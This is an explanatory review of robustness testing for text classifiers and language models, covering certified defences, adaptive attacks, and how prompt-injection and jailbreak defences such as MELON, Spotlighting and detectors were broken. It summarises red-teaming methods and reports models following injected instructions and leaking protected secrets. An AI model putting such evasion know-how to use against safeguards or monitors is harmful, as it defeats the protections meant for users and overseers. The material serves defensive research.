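*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to IMDB reviews and to SNLI, where the attacker could change only the second sentence of each pair. Each word had at most eight replacements, taken from its nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding space. A language model removed replacements that made the text much less likely. In the attack that Jia and colleagues built on, changing one word could alter which replacements were allowed elsewhere, so they fixed every word's list of replacements in advance from the original text. The median IMDB review still had $10^{31}$ permitted versions.

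They then measured each model's accuracy under a genetic attack and the share of texts for which IBP could prove that no permitted version changes the model's correct answer. The table gives both percentages for a convolutional network on IMDB and, on SNLI, a simpler model that ignores word order.

| Training | IMDB, genetic attack | IMDB, certified | SNLI, genetic attack | SNLI, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
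| Normal | 7.9 | 0.1 | 40.5 | 2.3 |
| Random substitutions added | 35.2 | 0.3 | 68.5 | 7.7 |
| Certified | 75.0 | 74.2 | 75.0 | 72.7 |

The true robust accuracy must lie between the two figures:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{true robust accuracy} \le \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

For the certified IMDB model, the gap is 0.8 percentage points, or eight of the 1,000 reviews tested. Further attacks on the same candidate sets could break at most those eight, a limit that no suite of attacks could establish. Certifying the 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours.

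For the model trained with random substitutions, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the genetic attack may have missed many errors or the proof may have been too loose.

Huang and colleagues found examples of both weak attacks and loose proofs. Their adversarially trained character model had 74.9% accuracy under HotFlip but only 25.8% when they checked every permitted version of each text, so the attack had missed many errors. Their normally trained word model got 69.8% of sentences right on every permitted version, but they describe IBP's bounds as very loose for any model not trained for IBP. A certified accuracy near zero is therefore poor evidence that a model is fragile. Certified training usually closes the gap between certified and tested accuracy, but it produces a different model, so it doesn't show whether the original was robust.

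### Making the worst case countable

Another approach is to design the classifier so that exhaustive search becomes practical. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) did this for typing errors. Its attacker may make one error in every word, as long as the word's first and last letters stay the same, so even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 permitted versions.

The RobEn defence sorts 100,000 common words into groups and replaces each word with a code for its group before the classifier receives the text. It gives a misspelling the code of the most common word that could have produced it. "Aet", for example, could come from "at" or "abet", and RobEn treats it as "at". Millions of misspelled versions of a text therefore become just a few coded versions. For 66% of the SST-2 reviews, there is only one coded version, so no permitted typing error can affect the classifier's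 answer. For nearly all the others, a program can run the classifier on every coded version.

The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over six language tasks. The attack is a beam search that tries only a small sample of errors at each step.

| System | No attack | Beam search | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2 | 6.6 | Too many texts to check |
| BERT with a typing-error corrector | 78.2 | 35.3 | Too many texts to check |
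| BERT with RobEn | 76.1 | 73.4 | 71.3 |

Against RobEn, this rather weak attack missed only about two points. It could have missed far more on the other two systems, since RobEn leaves so few distinct inputs to search. RobEn also lowers clean accuracy by ten points, because it gives some different words the same code.

Extending RobEn to synonyms may not be as easy as Jones and colleagues say. When Jia and colleagues grouped words by linking each one to its neighbours, 19,122 of 50,000 words ended up in a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". RobEn can split large groups, but every split leaves more coded texts to check.

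The papers by Huang, Jia and Jones each compare a single attack with an exact or certified figure, but none makes this comparison for a suite of attacks like those used in papers on text defences. The experiment would be easy to run on short sentences with a few thousand permitted versions, and would directly measure how much such a suite misses on texts of that length.

### Certificates from random copies

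IBP needs access to the network's layers, but *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) needs only the network's outputs, because it takes a vote over the outputs for many randomly altered copies of a text.

Each word has a pool of random replacements, and a word's synonyms usually have similar pools. If an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, many of the random copies could therefore have come from either version, which limits how far the vote can move. Let $o_i$ be the smallest share of the pool at position $i$ that the word has in common with any of its synonyms. No combination of swaps can change a label's share of the vote by more than

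$$q = 1 - o_1 \times o_2 \times \dots \times o_N.$$

SAFER certifies the text if the correct label leads the runner-up by more than $2q$. Suppose 90% of the copies vote positive and 10% negative, a lead of 0.8. With three replaceable words and an overlap of 0.95 each, $q$ is about 0.14, so the certificate holds easily. With ten such words, $q$ is about 0.40 and the certificate just fails. SAFER can still certify long reviews because words in a small group of synonyms all share one pool, so their overlap is 1 and they add nothing to $q$.

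On IMDB, SAFER certified 87.35% of reviews with BERT. Ordinary BERT had 91% accuracy on clean reviews and 20.1% under TextFooler. The certificate applies to the voting system, not to BERT alone. It is also statistical, because the program estimates the votes from a finite number of copies and allows a small chance, such as 1%, of certifying a text wrongly.

The size of the pools also affects both clean and certified accuracy. With a convolutional network and pools of up to 20 words, clean accuracy was 88.47% and certified accuracy was 65.58%. With pools of 100, they were 88.09% and 81.16%. With pools of 1,000, they fell to 67.54% and 65.13%, because so much random replacement destroyed the meaning of the reviews.

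### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only its own candidate set. The method of Jia and colleagues certified 74.2% of IMDB reviews in their own paper and 79.74% in the comparison by Ye and colleagues, who built their synonym lists differently. Both figures are correct for their respective candidate sets. In the 2021 comparison by Li and colleagues, SAFER with BERT had 39.5% accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler, compared with its certified 87.35%. This doesn't contradict the certificate, since TextFooler used other synonyms. Li and colleagues also averaged the copies' scores, at least on AG News, while the certificate assumes a vote.

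Bad synonyms in the lists can also make the certificate misleading. If a replacement changes the correct label, a model certified to ignore it is making a mistake. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) avoids having to decide which words are synonyms by proving, for some texts, that replacing a particular word with any other word can't change the model's answer. These proofs cover only one word at a time.

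Certified training usually lowers clean accuracy. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI. The IMDB network trained this way reached only 86% on its training data, so overfitting alone doesn't explain the drop, and making the network larger didn't help.

Scale is a harder limit for IBP. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for IBP on BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with depth. Voting methods like SAFER avoid this problem because they use only the network's outputs, but the same paper found that SAFER's clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82% as its robustness increased.

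### What can researchers certify now?

Proofs that go through the layers of a transformer, the type of network behind BERT and today's large language models, still work only on small models. One obstacle is that transformers multiply uncertain numbers together. If $q$ and $k$ each lie between 0 and 1, their product is at most $q$ and also at most $k$. When $q = 0.9$ and $k = 0.2$, the product is 0.18, so $k$ is a close upper bound and $q$ is a loose one. A method that always uses $q$ as the bound will often be far too pessimistic.

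In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) mix the two bounds and adjust the mixture separately for each multiplication until the proof succeeds. On six-layer transformers, the largest tested, this certified changes up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier method could. It averaged about 16 minutes per task on SST, compared with 11 seconds for the earlier method. The attacker could change only one word.

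That attacker also moves the word's vector a small distance instead of choosing from a list. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the permitted region may contain few meaningful words. If the region contains only "good", a certificate for it does not cover "decent", and PGD on word vectors has the same limitation.

Other recent work has kept to small models. *S-GBT* limits how quickly the output of a convolutional or recurrent network can change, and how quickly that rate of change can itself vary. On Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions sorted by topic, it reached 90.7% accuracy under a particle-swarm attack, measured only on texts that the model had already classified correctly. The model's clean accuracy was 63.3%, so the figure corresponds to roughly 57% of the whole test set. The paper's introduction calls the 90.7% "certified robust accuracy", but accuracy under attack is an upper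 bound on robust accuracy, whereas certified accuracy is a lower bound. The paper gives a mathematical bound that could support certificates, but it reports only clean accuracy and accuracy under attack.

The same experiments include a network trained with IBP, seven years after the first papers on the method for text. On IMDB, its accuracy was between 75.9% and 76.0% under three attacks that take their synonyms from different sources. The 2019 certificates remain valid because no new attack on the same candidates can overturn a correct proof. However, the models they cover are far smaller and less accurate than the ones people now use.

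Some newer certificates cover other changes. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) covers up to a fixed number of character insertions, deletions or replacements. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* still covers only one-for-one word replacements and leaves deletions to future work.

For large language models, researchers mostly certify classification by sampling, as SAFER does. *CluCERT* (2025) states its guarantee as the number of tokens an attacker can change without altering the label. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) offers a weaker guarantee that, when the format or wording of a prompt changes, the model will perform correctly on all but a set share of the variants (10% in its experiments). Ordinary models met this standard only to a limited extent. This guarantee may be enough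 for a user whose prompts vary by chance, but an attacker can search for variants in the remaining 10%.

Certifying free-form answers is even harder than certifying a classifier's single label, because a chatbot chooses each token based on all the tokens before it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes this problem for attackers who tamper with training data, where a proof about one token holds only if the attacker changes none of the earlier ones. A proof would also need a definition of which answers count as wrong, since a model can word a safe reply in many ways.

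## Does each defence need an attack designed against it?

Researchers can't yet prove much about large models, so they still have to test most defences by attacking them. The attacks in a fixed suite are older than the defence, and their designers tuned them on other models. A new defence can therefore pass the whole suite by violating one assumption that all the attacks share.

Suppose a classifier mislabels reviews that contain misspelled words, and its developer places a spelling corrector in front of it. A typo attack changes "a warm film" to "a wrm film", the corrector restores "warm", and the attack fails. Ten more typo attacks would probably fail the same way. A tester who knows about the corrector can look for errors that it doesn't fix. For example, a simple corrector would miss the error in "a warn film", because "warn" is a word. Readers will recognise the typo, but the classifier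 no longer receives the word that made the review positive.

### Spelling correctors against a freer attacker

*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019) proposed a better spelling corrector, a model that reads the whole misspelled sentence and predicts the intended word at each position. The classifier then works on the predicted words. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020) said that such a model easily stops character-level attacks, and focused on word substitutions.

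In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) challenged that belief with Charmer, an attack that can insert, delete or replace single characters. Charmer tries a test character at every position in the text, including the gaps between letters, and keeps the 20 positions where this does the most damage. It then tries every available character at those positions and keeps the most damaging result. It ranks the positions again after each change, whereas TextFooler ranks the words only once.

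Earlier tests of the word-recognition model, and of the RobEn defence by Jones and colleagues, used attackers who followed five rules. They did not change a word's first letter, did not change its last letter, skipped words of fewer than four letters, never changed the same word twice, and changed only lowercase English letters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues dropped these rules one at a time. The table gives Charmer's success rate, in percent, against BERT on SST-2 with each defence.

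| Rules for the attacker | Word recognition | RobEn |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 70.34 | 0.96 |
| May change short words | 74.61 | 0.96 |
| May change a word twice | 74.09 | 5.46 |
| May change last letters | 93.91 | 71.72 |
| May change first letters | 98.58 | 88.93 |
| Not limited to lowercase letters | 99.22 | 98.09 |
| No rules | 100.00 | 100.00 |

Without any defence, Charmer succeeded on 96.65% of texts under all five rules, so the word-recognition model gave only modest protection even against the restricted attacker. RobEn did what its designers claimed, since its exact guarantee covers typing errors inside a word. The lower rows use a different threat model, so they don't refute that guarantee, but they show how narrow it is, because an attacker who can insert a space or change a capital letter gets past RobEn almost every time.

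Abad Rocamora and colleagues accept that dropping the rules may make a single word unrecognisable, as long as the sentence keeps its meaning. The damage was usually small, with Charmer needing an average of 1.28 character changes to get past the word-recognition model without the rules.

Charmer uses a generic search that wasn't designed for either defence. Adapting it meant running it on the complete system and questioning the rules that both defences relied on. A test suite that followed those rules would have missed the weakness, however many attacks it contained.

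### Few text defences have faced adaptive tests

Adaptive tests of text classifiers seem to be rare. Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, observed that earlier papers on detecting adversarial texts had considered only attackers who didn't know about the detector. They tested two detectors in two ways. In one test, the attacker fooled the classifier alone and then submitted the altered texts to the defended system. In the other, the attacker ran the same attacks on the classifier and detector together.

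One of the detectors, FGWS, replaces rare words with their most common synonyms and checks how the classifier's output changes. The other, RS&V, is their own. It makes 25 copies of a text, replaces many of the words with random synonyms, and adds up the classifier's scores for the copies. If the total scores give a different label from the original text's, RS&V flags the text and returns the new label. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a convolutional network on AG News.

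| Defence | Attacker | GeneticAttack | PWWS | PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 43.6 | 37.1 | 36.4 |
| FGWS | Unaware of the detector | 76.2 | 75.8 | 76.2 |
| FGWS | Attacks the detector too | 48.3 | 45.4 | 42.7 |
| RS&V | Unaware of the detector | 84.1 | 85.1 | 86.8 |
| RS&V | Attacks the detector too | 83.3 | 81.4 | 84.8 |

FGWS lost most of its benefit, probably because an attacker can avoid rare words. RS&V held up well. Wang, Xiong and He suggest that its randomness makes it harder for the attacker to find a good search direction. That would explain why the search failed, but it doesn't show that few adversarial examples remain. A stronger test would average over many runs of the defence, as Athalye and colleagues did with randomised image defences.

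The rescaling experiment by Raina and colleagues is also an adaptive test, and it shows a whole suite of attacks failing at once. They ran four attacks on a film-review classifier whose published training method had made it overconfident. The table gives the classifier's accuracy, in percent, before and after they rescaled its confidence to a sensible range for the attacker's search.

| Model | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
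|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 31.39 | 17.82 | 20.42 | 20.11 |
| Published defence, ready-made attacks | 39.18 | 56.54 | 61.07 | 66.73 |
| Published defence, rescaled for the attack | 31.80 | 18.36 | 23.08 | 22.89 |

Before the correction, the defended model appeared more robust under all four attacks, and under three of them its accuracy was around three times that of the ordinary model. After the correction, almost none of the improvement remained. The attacks use different candidates, and one changes characters instead of words, but they all depend on the model's confidence.

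Raina and colleagues had to adapt even this simple correction to the model being attacked. For overconfident models, they could choose the rescaling by making the model's probabilities fit a set of unaltered, labelled reviews. This barely helped the attack against a model they had made extremely underconfident, whose accuracy under DeepWordBug fell only from 32.18% to 31.52%. Searching directly for the scale that made the attack most successful lowered accuracy to 21.98%.

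They also applied the correction to their own defence, which divides the model's scores by a large constant during training. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 18.79% to 26.83%, and under DeepWordBug from 21.11% to 35.18%, so the defence seems to give some real protection. But in Wang and Lin's benchmark, which reported no attack with rescaled scores, the same kind of training raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 by 35 points. The two gains aren't directly comparable because the models, datasets and constants differ, but the difference is large enough that somebody should repeat the benchmark with the correction.

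Other papers on text defences consider, in principle, attackers who know how the defence works. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) argues that adapting to its detector would take an attacker much more effort and might fail. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) assumes that attackers know the details of its detector, but tests it with four published attacks, among them DeepWordBug from 2018. Published attacks don't use those details unless they are adapted to the detector.

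### Thirteen image defences

Image researchers have much more experience with adaptive tests. Carlini and Wagner got past ten detectors of adversarial images by choosing a loss function for each (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, 2017). A year later, Athalye and colleagues defined an adaptive attack as one that the tester builds after the defence is completely specified. If the developers then change the defence, the tester has to adapt the attack again. Athalye and colleagues compared the final attack to a final run on test data, which researchers keep separate to avoid tuning a model to it.

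The advice had an effect. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of defence papers with an adaptive test rose from almost zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked 13 recent defences from three leading conferences, nearly all of which had been through such a test, and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. They chose the defences for the variety of their ideas rather than for being easy to break, and they reported all the results.

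One of the 13, ME-Net, deletes random pixels from a picture, then reconstructs and classifies it. Its developers tested it with BPDA, the method for getting past steps without usable gradients, and measured 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10, or 50% when ME-Net was combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions, and accuracy fell to 15% and 32% respectively. Adversarial training alone gives the same network more than 40%, so the combined defence was worse than one of its parts, probably because the attack used in training was too weak.

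Another defence, which had seemed likely to withstand attack, has a classifier and a separate detector for each class. If the classifier labels a picture "dog", the system accepts the label only if the dog detector gives a high enough score. The developers' adaptive attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among the detectors for wrong classes.

Suppose this attack has made the classifier label a cat "dog", and the dog detector's score is 1 while the ship detector's is 3. The attack will keep raising the ship score, although only the dog score matters. For each wrong class, Tramèr and colleagues instead made the classifier output that class and then raised the score of its detector. They kept the best result across classes. Robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%, with the detectors set to reject 5% of ordinary pictures.

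These attacks used known techniques, and most were simpler than the ones in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues recommend simplicity because a tester can find out why a simple attack failed. One paper's adaptive attack had combined four goals in a single loss function, where progress on one can easily undo progress on another. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched along the straight line between the original picture and a confidently misclassified version for a point that would pass both of the defence's checks. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero.

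Tramèr and colleagues argue against collecting all these techniques into one standard attack. Their informal "no-free-lunch" argument is that, for any given attack, somebody can build a defence that stops it without being robust. An example would be a spelling corrector that corrects only the typing errors in one published attack. They add that AutoAttack had been used to test four of the same defences and only partially succeeded against two that they broke completely. It also can't run directly on many defences that reject inputs. They therefore suggest using attacks from earlier papers only as a basic check, and moving those results to an appendix.

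The no-free-lunch argument shows that a standard attack can miss a defence's weaknesses, but not how often. Outside tests have rarely lowered AutoAttack's figures on the RobustBench leaderboard by much, but the leaderboard excludes randomised defences like ME-Net. A standard attack therefore seems fairly dependable for the kinds of defence it was built to test, and much less dependable for others. Comparisons of text defences have no such entry rules, and many of the defences randomise or rewrite the text.

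The 13 papers also show that a test described as adaptive can still be poor. Tramèr and colleagues found that developers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without considering how to change it for their own.

### Twelve defences for language models

Most defences for large language models address one of two problems. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model processes for the user, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them.

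Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that tests of these defences had become worse than tests of image defences were a decade earlier. Papers commonly reused fixed lists of old attack texts, or ran a general-purpose algorithm with a small budget and no changes. They attacked 12 defences with methods from four families:

- Gradient methods estimate which changes to the tokens will help, much as HotFlip does.
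- In reinforcement learning, a language model suggests attack texts and learns from the ones that work.
- In search methods, a language model rewrites the most promising attempts so far.
- In human red-teaming, people try to break the defence themselves. More than 500 took part in an online contest.

They chose the methods they expected to work best against each defence. The table gives the highest success rate they report for their automated attacks.

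| Defence | How it works | Adaptive success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an instruction optimised to block harmful answers | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested |
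| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text with a separate detector | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the model can still repeat a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the model | 95% |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues used the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which models carry out office tasks with software tools, and measured rates as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. MetaSecAlign's reported rate on the same benchmark was 2%.

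Attacks on MELON give a rough idea of how much an attacker gains from knowing how a defence works. MELON runs the model twice on the same material, once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise it. If the model attempts the same action in both runs, such as sending an email, MELON flags the material as containing an injection. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the language model writing the attacks was not told about MELON. Once that model knew how MELON worked, it found texts that triggered the action only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%. Much of the attack's success therefore came from optimising against the defended system, and a smaller part from understanding its design.

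Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure where they could, and warn that the scores may not be comparable across defences. The table is good evidence that the original claims were too strong, but it can't be used to rank the 12 defences.

The contest participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. On a selected set of scenarios, at least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them. This compares the best result from hundreds of people with that of one algorithm, so it doesn't show that a typical person does better. But a deployed system may also face hundreds of people. A tester who ran only the search attack would have missed the weakness in almost a third of these scenarios.

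### From 21.7% to 41.8%

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared static and adaptive attacks on seven prompt-injection defences, all of which Nasr and colleagues had also attacked. The static attacks were AgentDojo's fixed templates, while the adaptive ones were revised using the defended system's responses. For each defence, the comparison used the most successful attack of each type. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average success rate of these attacks was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

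However, the two figures for Qwen3-4B come from different sets of cases. The static attacks ran on 420 cases, and the adaptive attacks on a subset of 40 that He and colleagues describe as vulnerable. Running every adaptive attack on all 420 would have cost too much. If those 40 cases were easier to attack, static attacks would also have done better on them, and part of the 20-point rise would not be due to adaptation. Reporting the static results on the same 40 cases would show how large that part is. Each of the 40 cases also changes the success rate by 2.5 points.

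The paper proposes a defence, RETA, which trains the model to check whether its next action follows from the user's request. Each of six adaptive attacks succeeded against it at most 10% of the time. Adaptive attacks are a better test than a list of old attack texts, but RETA's designers ran these themselves, and the designers of most of the 13 image defences had also tested their own defences with adaptive attacks. The result will be stronger evidence for RETA once outsiders have tried to break it.

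### Skill, reproducibility and cost

The results of adaptive tests depend on the tester. Nasr and colleagues reached attack success rates of 96% against MetaSecAlign and 95% against MELON, while He and colleagues reached no more than 50% against either on Qwen3-4B. The models and test cases were different, so the testers' skill is only one possible reason for the gap. Results also depend on which model writes the attacks. In *MetaPI* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, a GPT model had a success rate of only 29% as the attacker because its safety training made it refuse to write the attacks. A defence tested with that model alone would look safer than it is.

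This is a serious problem for rankings, since a defence may rank higher only because its tester tried less hard. It is a weaker reason to go back to fixed attacks, because an unskilled adaptive test errs as a static one does, by missing adversarial examples. A researcher can also run both and count every success. Developers know their own defence best, although they have little to gain from breaking it. Nasr and colleagues advise them to spend time attacking it by hand, and to release the code in a form that lets others attack it too.

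A successful attack is usually easy to reproduce, because the tester can publish the altered inputs and anyone can run the model on them. Tramèr and colleagues released the code for all their attacks and contacted the developers of all 13 defences. Twelve teams replied and confirmed the results. A failed attempt is much harder to reproduce, particularly when it involves people, because nobody can repeat a contest with the same 500 participants and the same ideas.

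Shared software can help with the automated part. *PIArena* (2026) provides a common platform for prompt-injection tests, including an attack that revises its texts using feedback from the defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates adaptive attacks automatically. It also reports a control in which AgentDojo-style static attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, so any defence placed around that model would score nearly perfectly against those attacks.

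An automated attack adapts only in ways its designers anticipated. *AutoDojo* mainly rewords injected instructions, which works better against defences that use a learned model to judge the text. Two other defences, ROPE and CaMeL, track where information comes from and restrict what the system may do with it. Rewording can't get past these restrictions if the developers have specified them correctly. To test such a defence properly, somebody has to study the particular system and look for mistakes in its restrictions.

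The third difficulty is deciding how much computing power to allow the attacker. Nasr and colleagues allow a great deal, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much computing it takes to break. They distinguish codes that no existing computer could break from defences that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours. Assuming such a powerful attacker is sensible when testing a claim of robustness. But a developer who wants to discourage casual misuse may be satisfied with a defence that takes a lot of computing power to break, and Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors can be useful against unsophisticated attackers. Reporting the attack's success rate at several computing budgets would serve both purposes.

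In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to extract secrets that models were told to protect. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, with their default safety settings, revealed all of them within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so after a longer attack. Only one of the nine defence configurations in the main test leaked nothing, over 15,000 attacks. It used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user received it. All of those attacks came from one system, so a different one might still succeed.

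For text classifiers, a basic adaptive test can take little more work than a static one. Rescaling a model's scores requires only one extra number, and Raina and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for every robustness test. Wang, Xiong and He exposed the weakness of FGWS by running existing attacks on the complete system instead of the classifier alone.

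## Could language models get a standard attack, and would it help?

The hard part of testing a text classifier is deciding which inputs to allow. Once researchers have an altered review that keeps its correct label, a program can check the classifier's answer instantly. With a language model that writes free text, the hard part is deciding whether the reply is harmful. The attacker may send any prompt, because a chatbot should refuse to help with a crime however someone words the request.

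A prompt injection hides instructions in the material a model is working on. A program can often tell whether the attack worked, for example by checking whether the model sent an email the user never asked for. A jailbreak gets a model past its safeguards, and someone has to read the model's reply to tell whether the attack worked. Large tests produce too many replies for people to read, so researchers usually have another language model, called a judge, read them.

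Suppose an attack makes $n$ attempts at a harmful request $b$, and the model replies with $y_1, \dots, y_n$. The judge $h$ gives each reply a score from 0 (harmless) to 1, and the attack succeeds if the highest score passes a threshold $\tau$:

$$\max_{i \le n} h(b, y_i) > \tau.$$

The attack success rate is the share of requests for which this is true. It depends on the attack, but also on the requests, the number of attempts, the judge and the threshold.

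### Two benchmarks from 2024

Early papers made these choices very differently. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found at least nine different test set-ups in earlier work on automated attacks, and few papers had compared the same methods. It also found that nobody had standardised the maximum length of the model's reply. This setting alone could change an attack's success rate by up to 30% with the simple measures then in use, which searched the reply for particular phrases.

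HarmBench fixed several of these choices. It contains 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of which involve an image, on subjects from cybercrime to harassment. Researchers may use 100 of them for development but must not tune an attack or defence on the other 410. Each reply is limited to 512 tokens, but this doesn't restrict the number of attempts. For most behaviours, the judge is a version of the language model Llama 2 that Mazeika and colleagues trained for the purpose. It counts any clear attempt to comply as a success for the attacker, even malicious code that doesn't work, so that a model doesn't appear safe just because it is incompetent.

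Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attacks on 33 models and defences. No attack or defence was best throughout. Every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model was weak against at least one attack. Within a family of models, larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

One of the 18 attacks, GCG, has become a common baseline for language models, although it needs the model's weights. Geisler and colleagues adapted PGD itself to language models in 2024, and later papers cite it as another gradient-based reference. (The PGD in HarmBench is an attack on images.)

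Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues published a second benchmark, JailbreakBench, the same year. It has 100 harmful behaviours. At least five of its authors had also worked on RobustBench, the leaderboard for image defences.

Researchers still use both benchmarks, often as a source of requests. *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) took 100 requests from HarmBench but replaced its judge with StrongREJECT, which gives a graded score. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) judged replies with either Llama Guard 4 or OpenAI's moderation service. Two papers can therefore attack the same model with the same requests and report success rates that can't be compared.

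### More attempts, more false alarms

The number of attempts can matter as much as the design of the attack. If a prompt gets a harmful reply 1% of the time, a single attempt will probably fail, but 512 attempts have a 99.4% chance of at least one success. Beyer and colleagues point out that GCG normally collects only one reply, at the end, which takes less than 0.01% of its computation. When they moved some computation from improving prompts to collecting more replies, success rates rose by up to 37 percentage points without increasing total computation. The models' safety ranking could also change.

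More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model never produces a harmful reply, but the judge wrongly flags one reply in 1,000. With one attempt per request, the measured success rate will be about 0.1%. With 512 attempts, it will be

$$1 - 0.999^{512} \approx 40\%,$$

if the mistakes are independent. Unlike a test on a fixed set of permitted texts, a test that relies on an imperfect judge can therefore underestimate robustness as well as overestimate it.

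Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, measured how often judges are wrong. They ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench. StrongREJECT picked out the replies that it considered harmful, and people labelled 6,642 of these. According to the paper's counts, only 1,437 of them were harmful, or about 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless replies the other way round, but it also notes that low harm scores were the most common, which fits the counts.)

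Four other judges then rated a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, and on average they did only slightly better than guessing. Judges may do better on ordinary replies, because StrongREJECT had already flagged every reply in the study, and plain refusals are much easier to recognise. But the flagged replies determine an attack's success rate.

Combining several judges didn't solve the problem. On some requests, almost all of them gave the same wrong verdict. An attack called Best-of-N keeps trying random variations of a request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before Schwinn and colleagues corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. Attacks on classifiers can similarly exploit the model that checks the meaning.

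### Is the problem too vague to standardise?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that research on attacking and defending language models may go another decade without meaningful progress. They think its problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those in earlier work on images. Two of the four authors, Carlini and Tramèr, spent years breaking image defences and saw how slowly that field moved even with a precise problem.

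The problem is hard to define, first because "harmful" has no formal meaning. There is also no natural limit on the attacker like the per-pixel limit of 8/255 used for images. That limit exists because an attacker who replaces a cat with a dog hasn't fooled the classifier, but a language model should never give certain answers, whatever the prompt. Some researchers even let the attacker retrain the model or remove parts of it. Other successes are trivial, as when a model repeats harmful text that the attacker supplied and so reveals nothing new.

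The problems are harder to solve because an attack can't follow a gradient towards "harm". Attacks such as GCG instead raise the probability that the reply begins with words of agreement. Rando and colleagues describe this kind of search as close to random, and note that the strongest attacks still come from people. The contest run by Nasr and colleagues supports this. Designers of defences can train on known attacks or add filters, but without a precise goal or a limit on the attacker, they can't prove much about the result.

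Evaluation has other problems besides the judge's errors. A defence that filters replies with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly because both models miss the same harmful replies. Researchers also have to check that the defended model is still useful, since a model could avoid harmful replies by refusing every request. Companies often update their models without notice, so a result may be impossible to reproduce a month later.

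Some of these objections don't apply to prompt injection. Rando and colleagues accept that the attacker's goal is often clear and that a test can measure success directly. But the attacker can word and place the instructions in endless ways, and building a realistic test environment with working tools takes a lot of work.

Rando and colleagues also discuss four views more optimistic than their own. One is that the field has finally moved from toy problems to real security, which is inherently messy. Another is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than errors on images, because a model must never explain how to build explosives, whereas an image classifier still has to answer "cat" when the picture shows one. They reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions.

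Some developers hope that enough layers of filters will make failures rare. Rando and colleagues agree that filters protect users, but warn that complicated, secret systems are hard for outsiders to test. Others point out that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues answer that this may be true for typical attacks, but that the worst case has barely improved.

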